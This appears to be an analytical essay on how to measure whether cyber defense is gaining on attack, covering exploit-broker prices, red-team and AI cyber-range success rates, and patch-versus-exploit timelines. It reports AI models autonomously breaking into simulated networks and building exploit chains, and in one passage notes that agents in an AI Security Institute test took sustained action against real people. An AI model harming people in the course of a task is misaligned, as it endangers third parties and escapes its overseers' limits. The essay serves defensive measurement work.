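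Buyers also protect themselves by paying late. In 2015 someone leaked the files of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, and Tsyrklevich (2015) used them to reconstruct its purchases. The buyer typically paid only after receiving and testing the exploit. The catalogue lists one Adobe Flash exploit at $45,000, with half due first and the rest in two monthly installments. The researcher Max Smeets told Tech Monitor that Hacking Team's payments could stop if someone discovered the exploit in use elsewhere. If that had happened after the first payment for the Flash exploit, the seller would have received only $22,500.

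An exploit loses much of its value when the software maker learns of the flaw it uses. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market* found that zero-day exploits in criminal markets typically sold for more than $5,000 and that prices dropped sharply once a patch came out. Breaking into unpatched machines therefore becomes cheaper.

### Advertised offers and completed sales

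Most well-known exploit prices are offers, not sale prices. Zerodium, a broker that began publishing its prices in 2015, later offered up to $2.5 million for a full chain against Android phones. Dowd thinks almost nothing Zerodium received would have earned the full amount. That price was for an exploit that works silently and reliably on nearly every model, without any action by the phone's owner. Dowd's example is Stagefright, a group of flaws that affected most Android phones around 2015. Commentators assumed the flaws were worth a fortune, but leading public researchers spent a long time on them without producing a reliable remote exploit.

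According to Zapparoli Manzoni in *Shaping the future 0-day market*, Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, reports that its customers can use no more than 5 of every 100 exploits it receives. By the end of 2020, Crowdfense had invested $40 million in its purchasing program in less than three years. It handled 125 exploits in 2019. If it bought about that many every year, it paid an average of a little over $100,000 for each, though this is only a rough guess. Its highest offer at the time was $3 million.

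Different buyers can also value the same exploit very differently, so one offer or sale price can't be taken as the cost of breaking into the software. The catalogue includes a Linux exploit sold by the security researcher Charlie Miller, who described the sale in a 2007 paper. One US agency offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. Another agency had offered $10,000.

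The gap between advertised and actual prices is largest for Operation Zero, a Russian broker. In September 2023 it advertised up to $20 million for a full chain against iPhones or Android phones. Peter Williams, who became general manager of an American defense contractor's exploit-development business, stole exploits from the contractor over three years beginning in 2022 and sold them to Operation Zero. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, reports that Williams admitted selling eight "cyber-exploit components" and received about $1.3 million, an average of about $162,500 each, which is less than 1 percent of the advertised maximum.

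This doesn't show that Operation Zero pays a hundredth of what it promises, since a component is only part of a chain and prosecutors haven't said which products the eight components affected. A thief also has no development costs to recover and can't easily shop around for a better price. *Confirmed Historical Prices* mentions a $2 million contract that Williams signed in December 2023, so the broker may have promised more than it had paid when he was arrested. Schechter's definition leaves out the cost of paying an insider, which is how Operation Zero got eight working components without discovering or exploiting any vulnerability itself.

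### What the price lists show

Offers may still be useful for following a trend if brokers exaggerate by about the same amount each year. The following figures from *Confirmed Historical Prices* are the most each broker said it would pay.

| Date | Broker | Target | Highest offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone | $500,000, briefly $1 million |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone | $1.5 million |
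| January 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone or Android | $2 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | iPhone or Android | $3 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android | $2.5 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Phones, through text messages | $9 million |

According to the catalogue, *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* (Dellago, Simpson and Woods, 2022) estimated that brokers' published maximum prices rose by about 44 percent a year, doubling about every 23 months. Crowdfense's highest offer for a phone exploit rose more slowly, tripling in the five years after 2019, or about 25 percent a year. At 44 percent a year, it would have passed $18 million.

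The measured price trend depends heavily on the choice of broker. An analyst who followed Zerodium until 2019 and then switched to Operation Zero would find an eightfold rise in four years, much of which may be advertising. Brokers also enter and leave the market, and the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026. The catalogue's latest prices are from September 2019 for Zerodium and 2024 for Crowdfense. The catalogue also lists a cut in Operation Zero's offer from $20 million to $2.5 million in August 2025, but the headline of the article it cites is about a new company offering $20 million. These price lists therefore can't show how AI affected exploit prices in 2026.

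### The same price for opposite reasons

Better defenses and growing demand are both plausible explanations for the long rise in prices. Dowd attributes it mainly to better defenses. A chain that once needed about three exploits may now need five, and fewer people can build one. In *Selling 0-Days To Governments And Offensive Security Companies*, Shwartz (2019) describes a market with more offensive companies and brokers, and larger budgets, than five years earlier. If Dowd is right, phones have become harder to break into, but growing demand could have raised prices even if phones were as vulnerable as before.

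An example shows why the price of exploits can't establish whether software security has become defense-dominant. Suppose buyers will pay $2.9 million for the first exploit of the year and $100,000 less for each one after that. Developers need $1.1 million for the first exploit and $100,000 more for each one after that, because they start with the easiest flaws. At the tenth exploit both figures are $2 million, so ten exploits sell at that price. Each of the other rows in the table changes one side's figures by $1 million.

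| What changes | Price | Sales per year | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.0 million | 10 | None |
| Exploits become harder to build | $2.5 million | 5 | The product is harder to break into |
| More governments want exploits | $2.5 million | 15 | The product is no safer, and more buyers can attack it |
| Exploits become easier to build | $1.5 million | 15 | The product is easier to break into |
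| Buyers expect flaws to be fixed sooner | $1.5 million | 5 | Each exploit is useful for less time |

A rise to $2.5 million or a fall to $1.5 million could each be good or bad for defenders. Sales figures would distinguish these cases only when supply or demand changes alone. If exploits become harder to build just as more governments enter the market, the price rises to $3 million and sales stay at ten.

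iPhone exploits provide a real case of falling prices. In September 2019 Zerodium halved its offer for iPhone exploits that depend on a click from the victim, to $500,000, as PortSwigger's *Zerodium revamps exploit bounty payouts* reported. It also offered more for Android than for iPhones for the first time. Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said that iPhone exploits were flooding the market and that the company had begun refusing some of them, according to Computing's *Flooded market for iPhone security flaws makes Android zero-days worth more*. In 2020 Zerodium paused some of its iPhone purchases altogether. When a broker stops buying, the list price is no longer what a researcher could get for one more exploit.

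The obvious interpretation, which Bekrar shared, is that iPhones had become easier to break into. In AppleInsider's *Exploit resellers report glut of iOS vulnerabilities*, he attributed the higher Android price to Android's security improving with every release. But Charles Ragland of the security company Digital Shadows told SecurityWeek that Apple's generous rewards had probably attracted more researchers, who then found more flaws. If so, the iPhone may have become no weaker, and the extra searching could have made it safer once Apple fixed the reported flaws. Bekrar knew the market far better than outsiders, but as a buyer cutting prices, he also had a reason to tell sellers that supply was plentiful.

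### Exploits that don't last

Buyers pay for access over time, so how long an exploit lasts matters as much as its price. Zapparoli Manzoni puts the average life of an exploit at three to six months for phones, nine months for desktop products and a year or more for networking devices. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* cites a RAND study with a far longer average of seven years. Crowdfense may have chosen pessimistic averages, because it also advertised that 93 percent of the exploits it handled in 2019 were still zero-days after ten months.

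An agency that pays $1.2 million for an exploit lasting a year spends $100,000 a month on access. If the price drops to $600,000 but the exploit lasts only three months, access costs $200,000 a month. Spying on the same target continuously then costs twice as much, even though the price of an exploit has halved. But a thief who needs to get in only once pays half as much as before.

d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, argues that AI is shortening exploits' lives. d'Antoine works at Margin Research, a security company in New York, and uses "half-day" for an exploit whose flaw the manufacturer doesn't yet know about, in software that AI models examine so heavily that someone else will probably find it soon. Its buyer has to decide quickly whether to use it, and a rival may already have the same one. Buyers should therefore pay less for a half-day than for an ordinary zero-day,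 and d'Antoine expects the market to swing quickly between shortage and glut.

If d'Antoine is right, a fall in exploit prices in 2026 could be partly good news, mainly for people whose devices update quickly. Attackers could buy an exploit for less after its disclosure and still use it against a rural clinic that rarely installs patches.

### A Chrome exploit in six days

In August 2026 the security company XBOW built a full exploit chain against Google Chrome in six days. One researcher, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, directed AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The chain combined three previously unknown flaws and could run code on a Windows computer when its user opened a web page. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that XBOW disclosed the flaws to Google, which fixed them.

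Google paid the $250,000 in the headline as a reward, the most it offers for a single report. An attacker might have paid much more, since Crowdfense had offered up to $3 million for a Chrome zero-day in 2024. XBOW's AI charges for the six days came to about $40,000, but the full cost of building the chain also includes Dolan-Gavitt's time and the months of work beforehand. The company had set itself the challenge in January, and its first Chrome chain took two months.

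Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months, or 24 to 36 person-months. Even if the preparation took several people several months, the next chain would presumably cost much less than the first. By Schechter's reasoning, the reward also puts an upper bound of $250,000 on the cost of breaking Chrome in August 2026, because XBOW handed over a working exploit for that amount. But XBOW also got publicity and might have accepted less than the work cost, which makes the bound less certain.

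The case also provides some support for d'Antoine. Google already knew about one flaw that XBOW had planned to use, and the chain still worked only because XBOW had a substitute ready. By September 3, less than four weeks after XBOW finished, Google had fixed the two flaws that have public identifiers. That shows how fast Google fixes reported flaws, but a secret exploit might have lasted longer. Exploit prices fall both when exploits become cheaper to produce and when they stop working sooner. If Chrome exploits sold for half as much next year, the price alone would not show whether attackers were breaking in more easily or losing access sooner.

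### What else an analyst would need

Prices would be much more informative if the number of exploits sold were also known, which would help separate a shortage of exploits from a surge in demand. Sales records would also have to identify repeat sales, so that one exploit sold to five agencies isn't counted as five exploits.

With data on how long exploits last, an analyst could convert prices into the cost of access per month. The average lifetime will be too long if it leaves out exploits that stopped working before the final payment. Production costs would help show whether prices rose because targets became harder to exploit or because buyers had more money. If the price of a Chrome exploit chain doubled while the labor and computing needed to build one stayed the same, Chrome would not have become more secure. XBOW has provided one partial figure for production cost, and Crowdfense has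 provided lifetimes for one year's exploits, but these figures cover different products at different times. Brokers probably have much better data but little reason to publish it.

Even with all of this, phone and browser prices would cover only some of the world's best-defended products. Defense dominance depends on whether people with little money are safe, and attackers can reach many of them without spending millions. Alongside the $9 million phone offer, *Confirmed Historical Prices* lists a forum advertisement offering a zero-day in an internet-connected device for about $1,000.

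Prices for completed break-ins may be more useful than prices for exploits. A 2024 leak from i-Soon, a Chinese contractor that hacks for government agencies, included prices of $10,000 to $75,000 per email inbox. The customer pays for the inbox whether i-Soon used a zero-day, an old flaw or a stolen password, so the price reflects whatever route was available. Such prices still include a profit and depend on how many targets the cost is spread across. A leaked 2016 price list from the spyware company NSO Group works out at $115,000 per phone for a customer with ten targets, but about $17,700 for one with 110. A steady rise in the price of break-ins at small, poorly protected organizations, with no rise in demand, would be much better evidence that defense is gaining than another record offer for an iPhone exploit.

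## How often test attacks succeed

Defenders can measure how hard they are to break into by hiring a red team and counting how often it gets in, rather than inferring it from market prices. The success rate estimates the chance that this team, with its budget, access and time, beats this defense. A team that starts with an employee's password will do better than one that starts from the public internet, and a hospital that holds off amateurs for a week may not hold off experts for a month.

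AI agents have made such tests much easier to repeat, because an operator can reset a simulated network and run the same attack again. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built several of these networks, called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. Estimates of how long a human expert would need range from 14 to 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

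### Success and effort

Suppose red teams break into two networks 10 percent of the time when they spend $100. They then try larger budgets.

| Attacker's budget | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | 10% |
| $1,000 | 12% | 65% |
| $10,000 | 13% | nearly 100% |

Both networks have the same success rate in the $100 test, though only A comes close to defense dominance. B's success rates match those of an attacker who repeats the $100 attempt with an independent 10 percent chance each time. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. A's success rates barely rise because repeated attempts fail for the same reason. For example, the attack may work only if an employee has made a certain mistake, and trying it ten times doesn't change whether anyone has.

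So far, AI attackers have kept doing better when given more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the AI Security Institute, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing added roughly the same amount to a model's performance, and the researchers saw no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) improved results by up to 59 percent and required no special skill from the operator.

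In separate tests with the security company Irregular, the AI Security Institute found that recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow, and that some then solved tasks no model had solved before. A failure on a small budget is therefore weak evidence of a strong defense. A success rate that stops rising as the budget grows would be stronger evidence, but the attacker might have run out of ideas. Testers can check for this by planting a flaw and seeing whether the attacker finds it.

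### What a run of failures can establish

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

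| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A clinic's defenses could still fail one time in ten even after its red team has failed 30 times in a row. At that rate, the next 30 attempts will almost certainly include at least one break-in. The same arithmetic applies outside software, for instance to trial orders that testers send to companies that screen DNA purchases.

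Even very low success rates matter when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of producing at least one breach. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 3,000 failed attempts in a row, far more than a human red team could make against one client. Lohn lists needing only one success among attackers' advantages, along with choosing whom to strike and when. The size of this advantage depends on the target, since a thousand clinics can recover from a breach at one of them much more easily than a nuclear plant can recover from one breach in a thousand attempts.

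The bound is weaker when testers resemble each other. Suppose the 30 failures came from five AI models that made six attempts each, and every model tried the same approach all six times. The clinic has effectively run five independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 10 percent to 45 percent. If all five models also overlook the same kind of attack, thousands of failures wouldn't show whether an attacker who thinks of it would succeed.

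The free software-analysis program radare2 has one maintainer, pancake, who works on it as a hobby. Early in 2026, pancake fixed every bug that OpenAI's Daybreak system had found in it. In October, Anthropic's scanner sent 372 more reports, and pancake spotted no false alarms among them (*Myths in R2Land*, 2026). The second search may have found bugs the first missed because the two systems have different blind spots, but it also came months later, so better models may explain just as much.

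Real attacks can also be correlated. If a criminal group uses one exploit against a thousand clinics with identical software, it will probably get into nearly all of them or none. If the exploit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, the expected number of breaches is one, the same as if each attack succeeded or failed independently, but there is a 99.9 percent chance of no breaches and a 0.1 percent chance of a thousand. Years without a breach are therefore weaker evidence of security when everyone runs the same software.

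### Tests that score both sides

Most red-team results cover only attacks. Two tests from 2025 also scored repair. The AI models they used are now badly out of date, but the tests still show how much their design affects the result.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent of those planted, or about 80 percent of the number found). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent. Part of the improvement in patching may come from a rule change, because semifinalists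 could patch only flaws they had discovered themselves.

DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, from the team that came second, counts each successful step as a task, such as demonstrating a flaw, patching it or assessing a report, so finding and fixing one flaw counts as more than one task. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. That overestimates the cost for one efficient defender, because seven teams duplicated each other's work and the money also paid for other findings.

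The scores also don't measure skill alone. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the systems' code and records and found that two of the strongest systems had stopped working partway through. They also ran a standard technique called fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed inputs until something breaks, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. Nearly all the teams' systems included fuzzing, so the seven teams' results were far from independent.

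The challenge didn't measure how often attacks beat defenses either, because teams in 2025 only found and repaired flaws, and nobody tried to break in afterward. In an earlier DARPA contest, which ended in 2016, teams attacked each other's patched programs.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) included attack tasks. It used 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Eight AI agents got up to three attempts at each task.

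| Task | Best success rate | Highest total reward value |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw without hints | 12.5% | $3,720 |
| Exploit a flaw after reading a description of it | 67.5% | Not priced |
| Repair a flaw after reading a description of it | 90% | $14,422 |

The researchers didn't put a dollar value on exploitation because the harm from an attack is harder to price than a report or a fix. Repair appears to be ahead of attack, but the agents could read about the flaw before repairing it, while a real defender has to find it first. Which side is ahead also depends on the software through which a model works. In a commercial coding tool, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 87.5 percent of the flaws and exploited 57.5 percent, but in the researchers' own simpler setup, essentially the same model repaired 60 percent and exploited 67.5 percent.

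More recent work suggests that tests like these overstate how well AI repairs software. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six serious, complex flaws to fix. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't break anything else, and few patches met that standard. Some passed the available tests without fixing the underlying mistake. BountyBench would have missed some of these failures, because it checked each patch mainly against one exploit. However, the six flaws were chosen to be difficult, so they are no more typical than BountyBench's 40, which had all already earned someone a reward.

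Outside contests, other people have to accept and install a fix. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the DARPA finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 real projects. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws in important software, has reported thousands. Only 217 of those had been fixed seven months after the project began, according to an analyst quoted in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). That is a much smaller share than the 80 percent fixed in DARPA's final, where patches needed nobody's approval.

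### Simulated networks in 2026

Shortly after Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because Mythos Preview's three successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and GPT-5.5's two with a rate of about 3 to 56 percent. By August, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) had concluded that breaking into a weakly defended company network without human help was "no longer confined to a small set of closed models", whose makers control who can use them.

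The success rate of long attacks can rise suddenly. If an attack takes 32 steps and the attacker has the same independent probability of completing each one, the chance of finishing is that probability to the 32nd power.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 96% | 27% |
| 99% | 72% |

This model is rough because real attackers can retry a failed step, but it shows why a success rate near zero can be misleading. An attacker that raises its success rate per step from 80 to 90 percent has halved its errors, but ten test runs would probably show no successes before or after the change. The number of steps completed gives an earlier warning. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, before any model had completed them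 all.

The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But GPT-5.6 Sol built XBOW's Chrome exploit under a researcher's direction, so a model that fails alone may still succeed with expert help.

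GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, 12 successes and no failures put the model's true success rate on this network above about 78 percent. But the testers had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave it a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organizations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

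### Five exploits and no failure count

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five successful laboratory attacks by an unreleased model on some of the world's most widely used software. The table is based on the summary in The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026).

| Target | What the attack achieved | What it required |
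|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Ran code on the computer | The user visits one web page |
| Safari | Read data from other sites where the user is signed in | The user visits one web page |
| Android | Copied data from a locked phone | The attacker has the phone |
| Windows | Crashed a server and kept it down | The server accepts a certain type of web traffic |
| Linux | Took full control of a server | The server uses a certain networking feature |

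Anthropic reported the flaws to the software makers and says all of them have been fixed. The Hacker News found no public record of the Android fix. Anthropic also says the work took little human involvement, but The Hacker News points out that the company doesn't break down what people did at each step.

These results show that attacks on some of the best-defended products can succeed, but they don't give a success rate, because five successes could have come from five attempts or five hundred. Anthropic has published figures that include failures for flaws that already had patches. A patch gives an attacker a strong hint about where the flaw was. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows.

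### Targets, rules and missing defenders

The choice of targets can largely determine how often a red team succeeds. The organizers of DARPA's final deliberately included flaws that standard tools could find, because they wanted to test repair. Companies that hire red teams often exclude fragile or critical systems, and organizations that can't afford a red team don't appear in the data.

Rules of engagement usually make attacks harder for testers than for criminals. A red team normally can't bribe employees or endanger patients, and it must stop when its contract ends. AI tests also need limits. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security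 Institute, 2026) describes the tighter controls the institute has since introduced. These controls were clearly necessary, but success rates from before and after the change may not be comparable.

Tests without active defenders make attack look easier. In its report on Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute said it couldn't be sure that models would beat a well-defended system, because nobody was defending its ranges and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. Alarms could matter a lot, since in March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre considered attacks by then-current models noisy and fairly easy to detect. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that AI attackers left warning signals when they faced defenses, and that their results varied greatly from run to run. Both findings predate the models that solved Zero Energy. The institute is now building tests with active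 defenses, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

For some organizations, though, an undefended test is realistic. A rural clinic with one part-time technician has nobody watching its network on most nights. Defense isn't dominant unless that clinic is safe too, so a successful attack on an unwatched network is relevant evidence, even if it is less relevant to a bank with a round-the-clock security team.

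### Training for the test

A success rate loses meaning when defenders prepare for the particular test. Suppose attackers have 100 methods, and a clinic's defenses stop half of them. A red team tries 20 typical methods and succeeds with 10, or 50 percent. The clinic then blocks all 20, and the red team's success rate drops to zero. But 40 of the other 80 methods still work, so real attackers have lost only 10 of the 50 methods that worked before.

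If test attacks on a clinic's network succeed less often over time, the network may be safer, the clinic may have learned to stop only the methods the testers use, or it may have hired a weaker red team. Testers can distinguish these explanations by saving some methods for the final round or by bringing in a new team. If the new team breaks in as often as the first team originally did, the clinic has mostly learned to stop the first team's methods.

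Tests can overstate an AI attacker's skill if the model has already seen the flaws in its training data. The agents in BountyBench found flaws worth $9,700, but companies had published $1,780 worth of these before the models' training data ended. DARPA's organizers wrote most of the flaws for their test from scratch to avoid this problem.

### Trends from repeated tests

Supporters of these tests can reply that a biased test still shows a trend if it stays the same. If no one watches the simulated network in any of the tests, the lack of defenders can't explain why a newer model gets further than an older one.

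Anthropic's Firefox experiment shows how large such a trend can be. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to attack a weakened test version of the browser and got two exploits in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it got 181 exploits. The increase is far too large to be luck, though neither number is the success rate against a real Firefox user.

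The AI Security Institute also tracks the length of the tasks models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. But a fixed test eventually becomes too easy to measure further progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without a cap on tokens, success rates would already be too high for reliable estimates of task length.

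These trends also show only that attackers are improving, because the defense never changes. To track the balance between attack and defense, a tester has to update both sides, for example by testing attackers from two years against typical clinic networks from the same two years.

| | 2025 network | 2026 network |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 attacker | 20% | 5% |
| 2026 attacker | 80% | 20% |

Clinics in 2026 are as likely to be breached as they were in 2025, if attackers try as often. Updating only the attacker in the test would raise the success rate from 20 to 80 percent and wrongly suggest that defenders were losing badly, while updating only the network would lower it from 20 to 5 percent and wrongly suggest the reverse. Testers can fill in the lower left of such a table early by running stronger unreleased models against today's defenses, which shows how those defenses would hold up against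 future attackers.

The AI Security Institute's ranges can't supply the whole table. The institute made Zero Energy harder than The Last Ones in order to challenge better models, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much ordinary companies improved their security between April and December. Measuring that would mean surveying small organizations each year, building a network like theirs, and attacking it with the best tools available, using the same set of budgets every time.

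## Time from discovery to patch and to attack

A test attack shows whether someone can break in on the day of the test. Between tests, a clinic's safety depends largely on whether it repairs newly discovered flaws before attackers use them. Several companies publish figures on how fast each side moves. Most of these figures suggest that attackers have sped up a great deal over the past eight years, but the figures for defenders are less consistent.

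### One flaw, several intervals

A vulnerability has five important dates: its discovery, its public disclosure, the release of a patch, the installation of that patch by a particular organization, and the first known attack. These can come in almost any order. Lidestri and Rowe, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, modeled the intervals between these dates and found that the gap between disclosure and patch was distributed symmetrically around zero, so patches came out before disclosure about as often as after it.

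Here are the dates for Log4Shell, with an imaginary clinic added at the end.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| November 24 | An engineer reports the flaw to Apache |
| December 1 | First known attack |
| December 6 | Apache releases a patch |
| December 9 | An exploit appears on GitHub, and the flaw becomes widely known |
| December 15 | The clinic installs the patch |

Three intervals follow from these dates:

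Time to exploit = first known attack − patch release (or disclosure)

Time to remediate = installation − patch release (or disclosure)

Exposure window = installation − first known attack

Counted from the patch, the time to exploit is −5 days and the clinic's time to remediate is 9 days. Counted from December 9, they are −8 and 6 days. The exposure window, when somebody was attacking a flaw that the clinic had not yet repaired, is 14 days either way because the starting date cancels out.

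The exposure window can also be negative, when a customer installs the patch before the first known attack. In February 2026 an AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust. Google saw the first group of attackers use it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven. A customer who installed the patch one day after disclosure had a window of 1 − 4 = −3 days. A customer who took 87 days had a window of 83 days.

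Fast patching can't always make the window negative. If the clinic had installed the Log4j patch as soon as Apache released it, the window would still have been five days. When attacks begin before a patch exists, only other defenses, such as switching off the vulnerable feature, can help. A long window also doesn't mean that the organization was broken into, since the first attack may have hit one embassy and nobody else for months.

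### From 63 days to minus 7

The best-known figures on time to exploit come from Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins and now belongs to Google.

| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The two earliest values come from Rigby's *Time-To-Exploit*, the next two from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the last two from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

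These are means, measured from the release of the patch, though some readers have mistaken them for medians. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's own summary of its annual report, calls the latest value an estimated mean and takes it to show that attackers now routinely strike before a patch exists. A negative mean doesn't imply that the median exploited flaw was attacked before its patch, although *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne), a widely sourced chart of the trend, interprets it that way. If attackers first use nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean is −7 days and the median is 3 days.

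In Mandiant's data, the mean and median differ just as much, but in the opposite direction. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) examined 60 vulnerabilities from the beginning of 2018 to the third quarter of 2019 and found that attackers had used 58 percent of them before a patch was available. The median time to exploit in that sample was therefore already negative, while Mandiant's average was 63 days.

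A few very old flaws can produce an average that high. Metrick and colleagues mention one with a 2010 identifier that attackers were first seen using in 2019. If its patch was nine years old by then, it alone would add about 55 days to the mean of a sample of 60 flaws.

*Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a Google notice (matthewnichols, 2024), reports that Mandiant studied 138 exploited vulnerabilities, all of which had become public in 2023. Because the notice appeared in October 2024, the sample could not include a flaw first exploited more than about 22 months after disclosure. Part of the fall in the average time to exploit may reflect this change in which flaws Mandiant counted.

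Another part of the drop in average time to exploit comes from the mix of zero-days and n-days. Mandiant counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before the patch came out, and as an n-day if they first used it afterward. Zero-days made up 97 of the 138 flaws in 2023, or 70 percent, compared with 58 percent in the earlier study. Since every zero-day has a negative time to exploit, a larger share of them lowers the average even if attackers work no faster. Better detection of zero-days also lowers the average, though it would help defenders.

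The n-days allow a fairer comparison of speed.

| First used after the patch | 2018–19 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws | about 25 | 41 |
| Share used within a week | about 29% | 29% |
| Share used within a month | about 64% | 56% |

The shares for 2023 come from CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, and the earlier ones are calculated from percentages reported by Metrick and colleagues. The samples are small, but they show no sign that attackers got faster at exploiting newly patched flaws between 2018–19 and 2023, even though the headline average fell by 58 days. Mandiant reported that n-day exploitation was speeding up, which may be true relative to 2021–22.

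The dates are also rough. Victims often don't disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter. Mandiant regards its estimates as conservative because unseen attacks may have happened earlier. An error of a few weeks in each date matters little when the average is 63 days, but it makes the difference between −1 and −7 days hard to interpret.

### 771 days for the same year

Zero Day Clock's *The Collapse*, a website that presents falling exploit times as a crisis, reports that the time to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 days in 2021, 6 days in 2023 and 4 hours in 2024. For 2025, it reports that attackers used most of the exploited flaws before disclosure.

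The Zero Day Clock's figure is a median, counted from when a vulnerability gets its public entry in the CVE list, the standard catalogue of known flaws. Neither the starting point nor the use of a median explains the large gap from Mandiant's figure, which is a mean. Mandiant's median for roughly the same period was below zero, so comparing medians would widen the gap. The two sources must be counting very different sets of flaws. Mandiant's set leans toward flaws that spies and organized criminals used early, while the Zero Day Clock's evidently includes many that nobody was seen using until years later.

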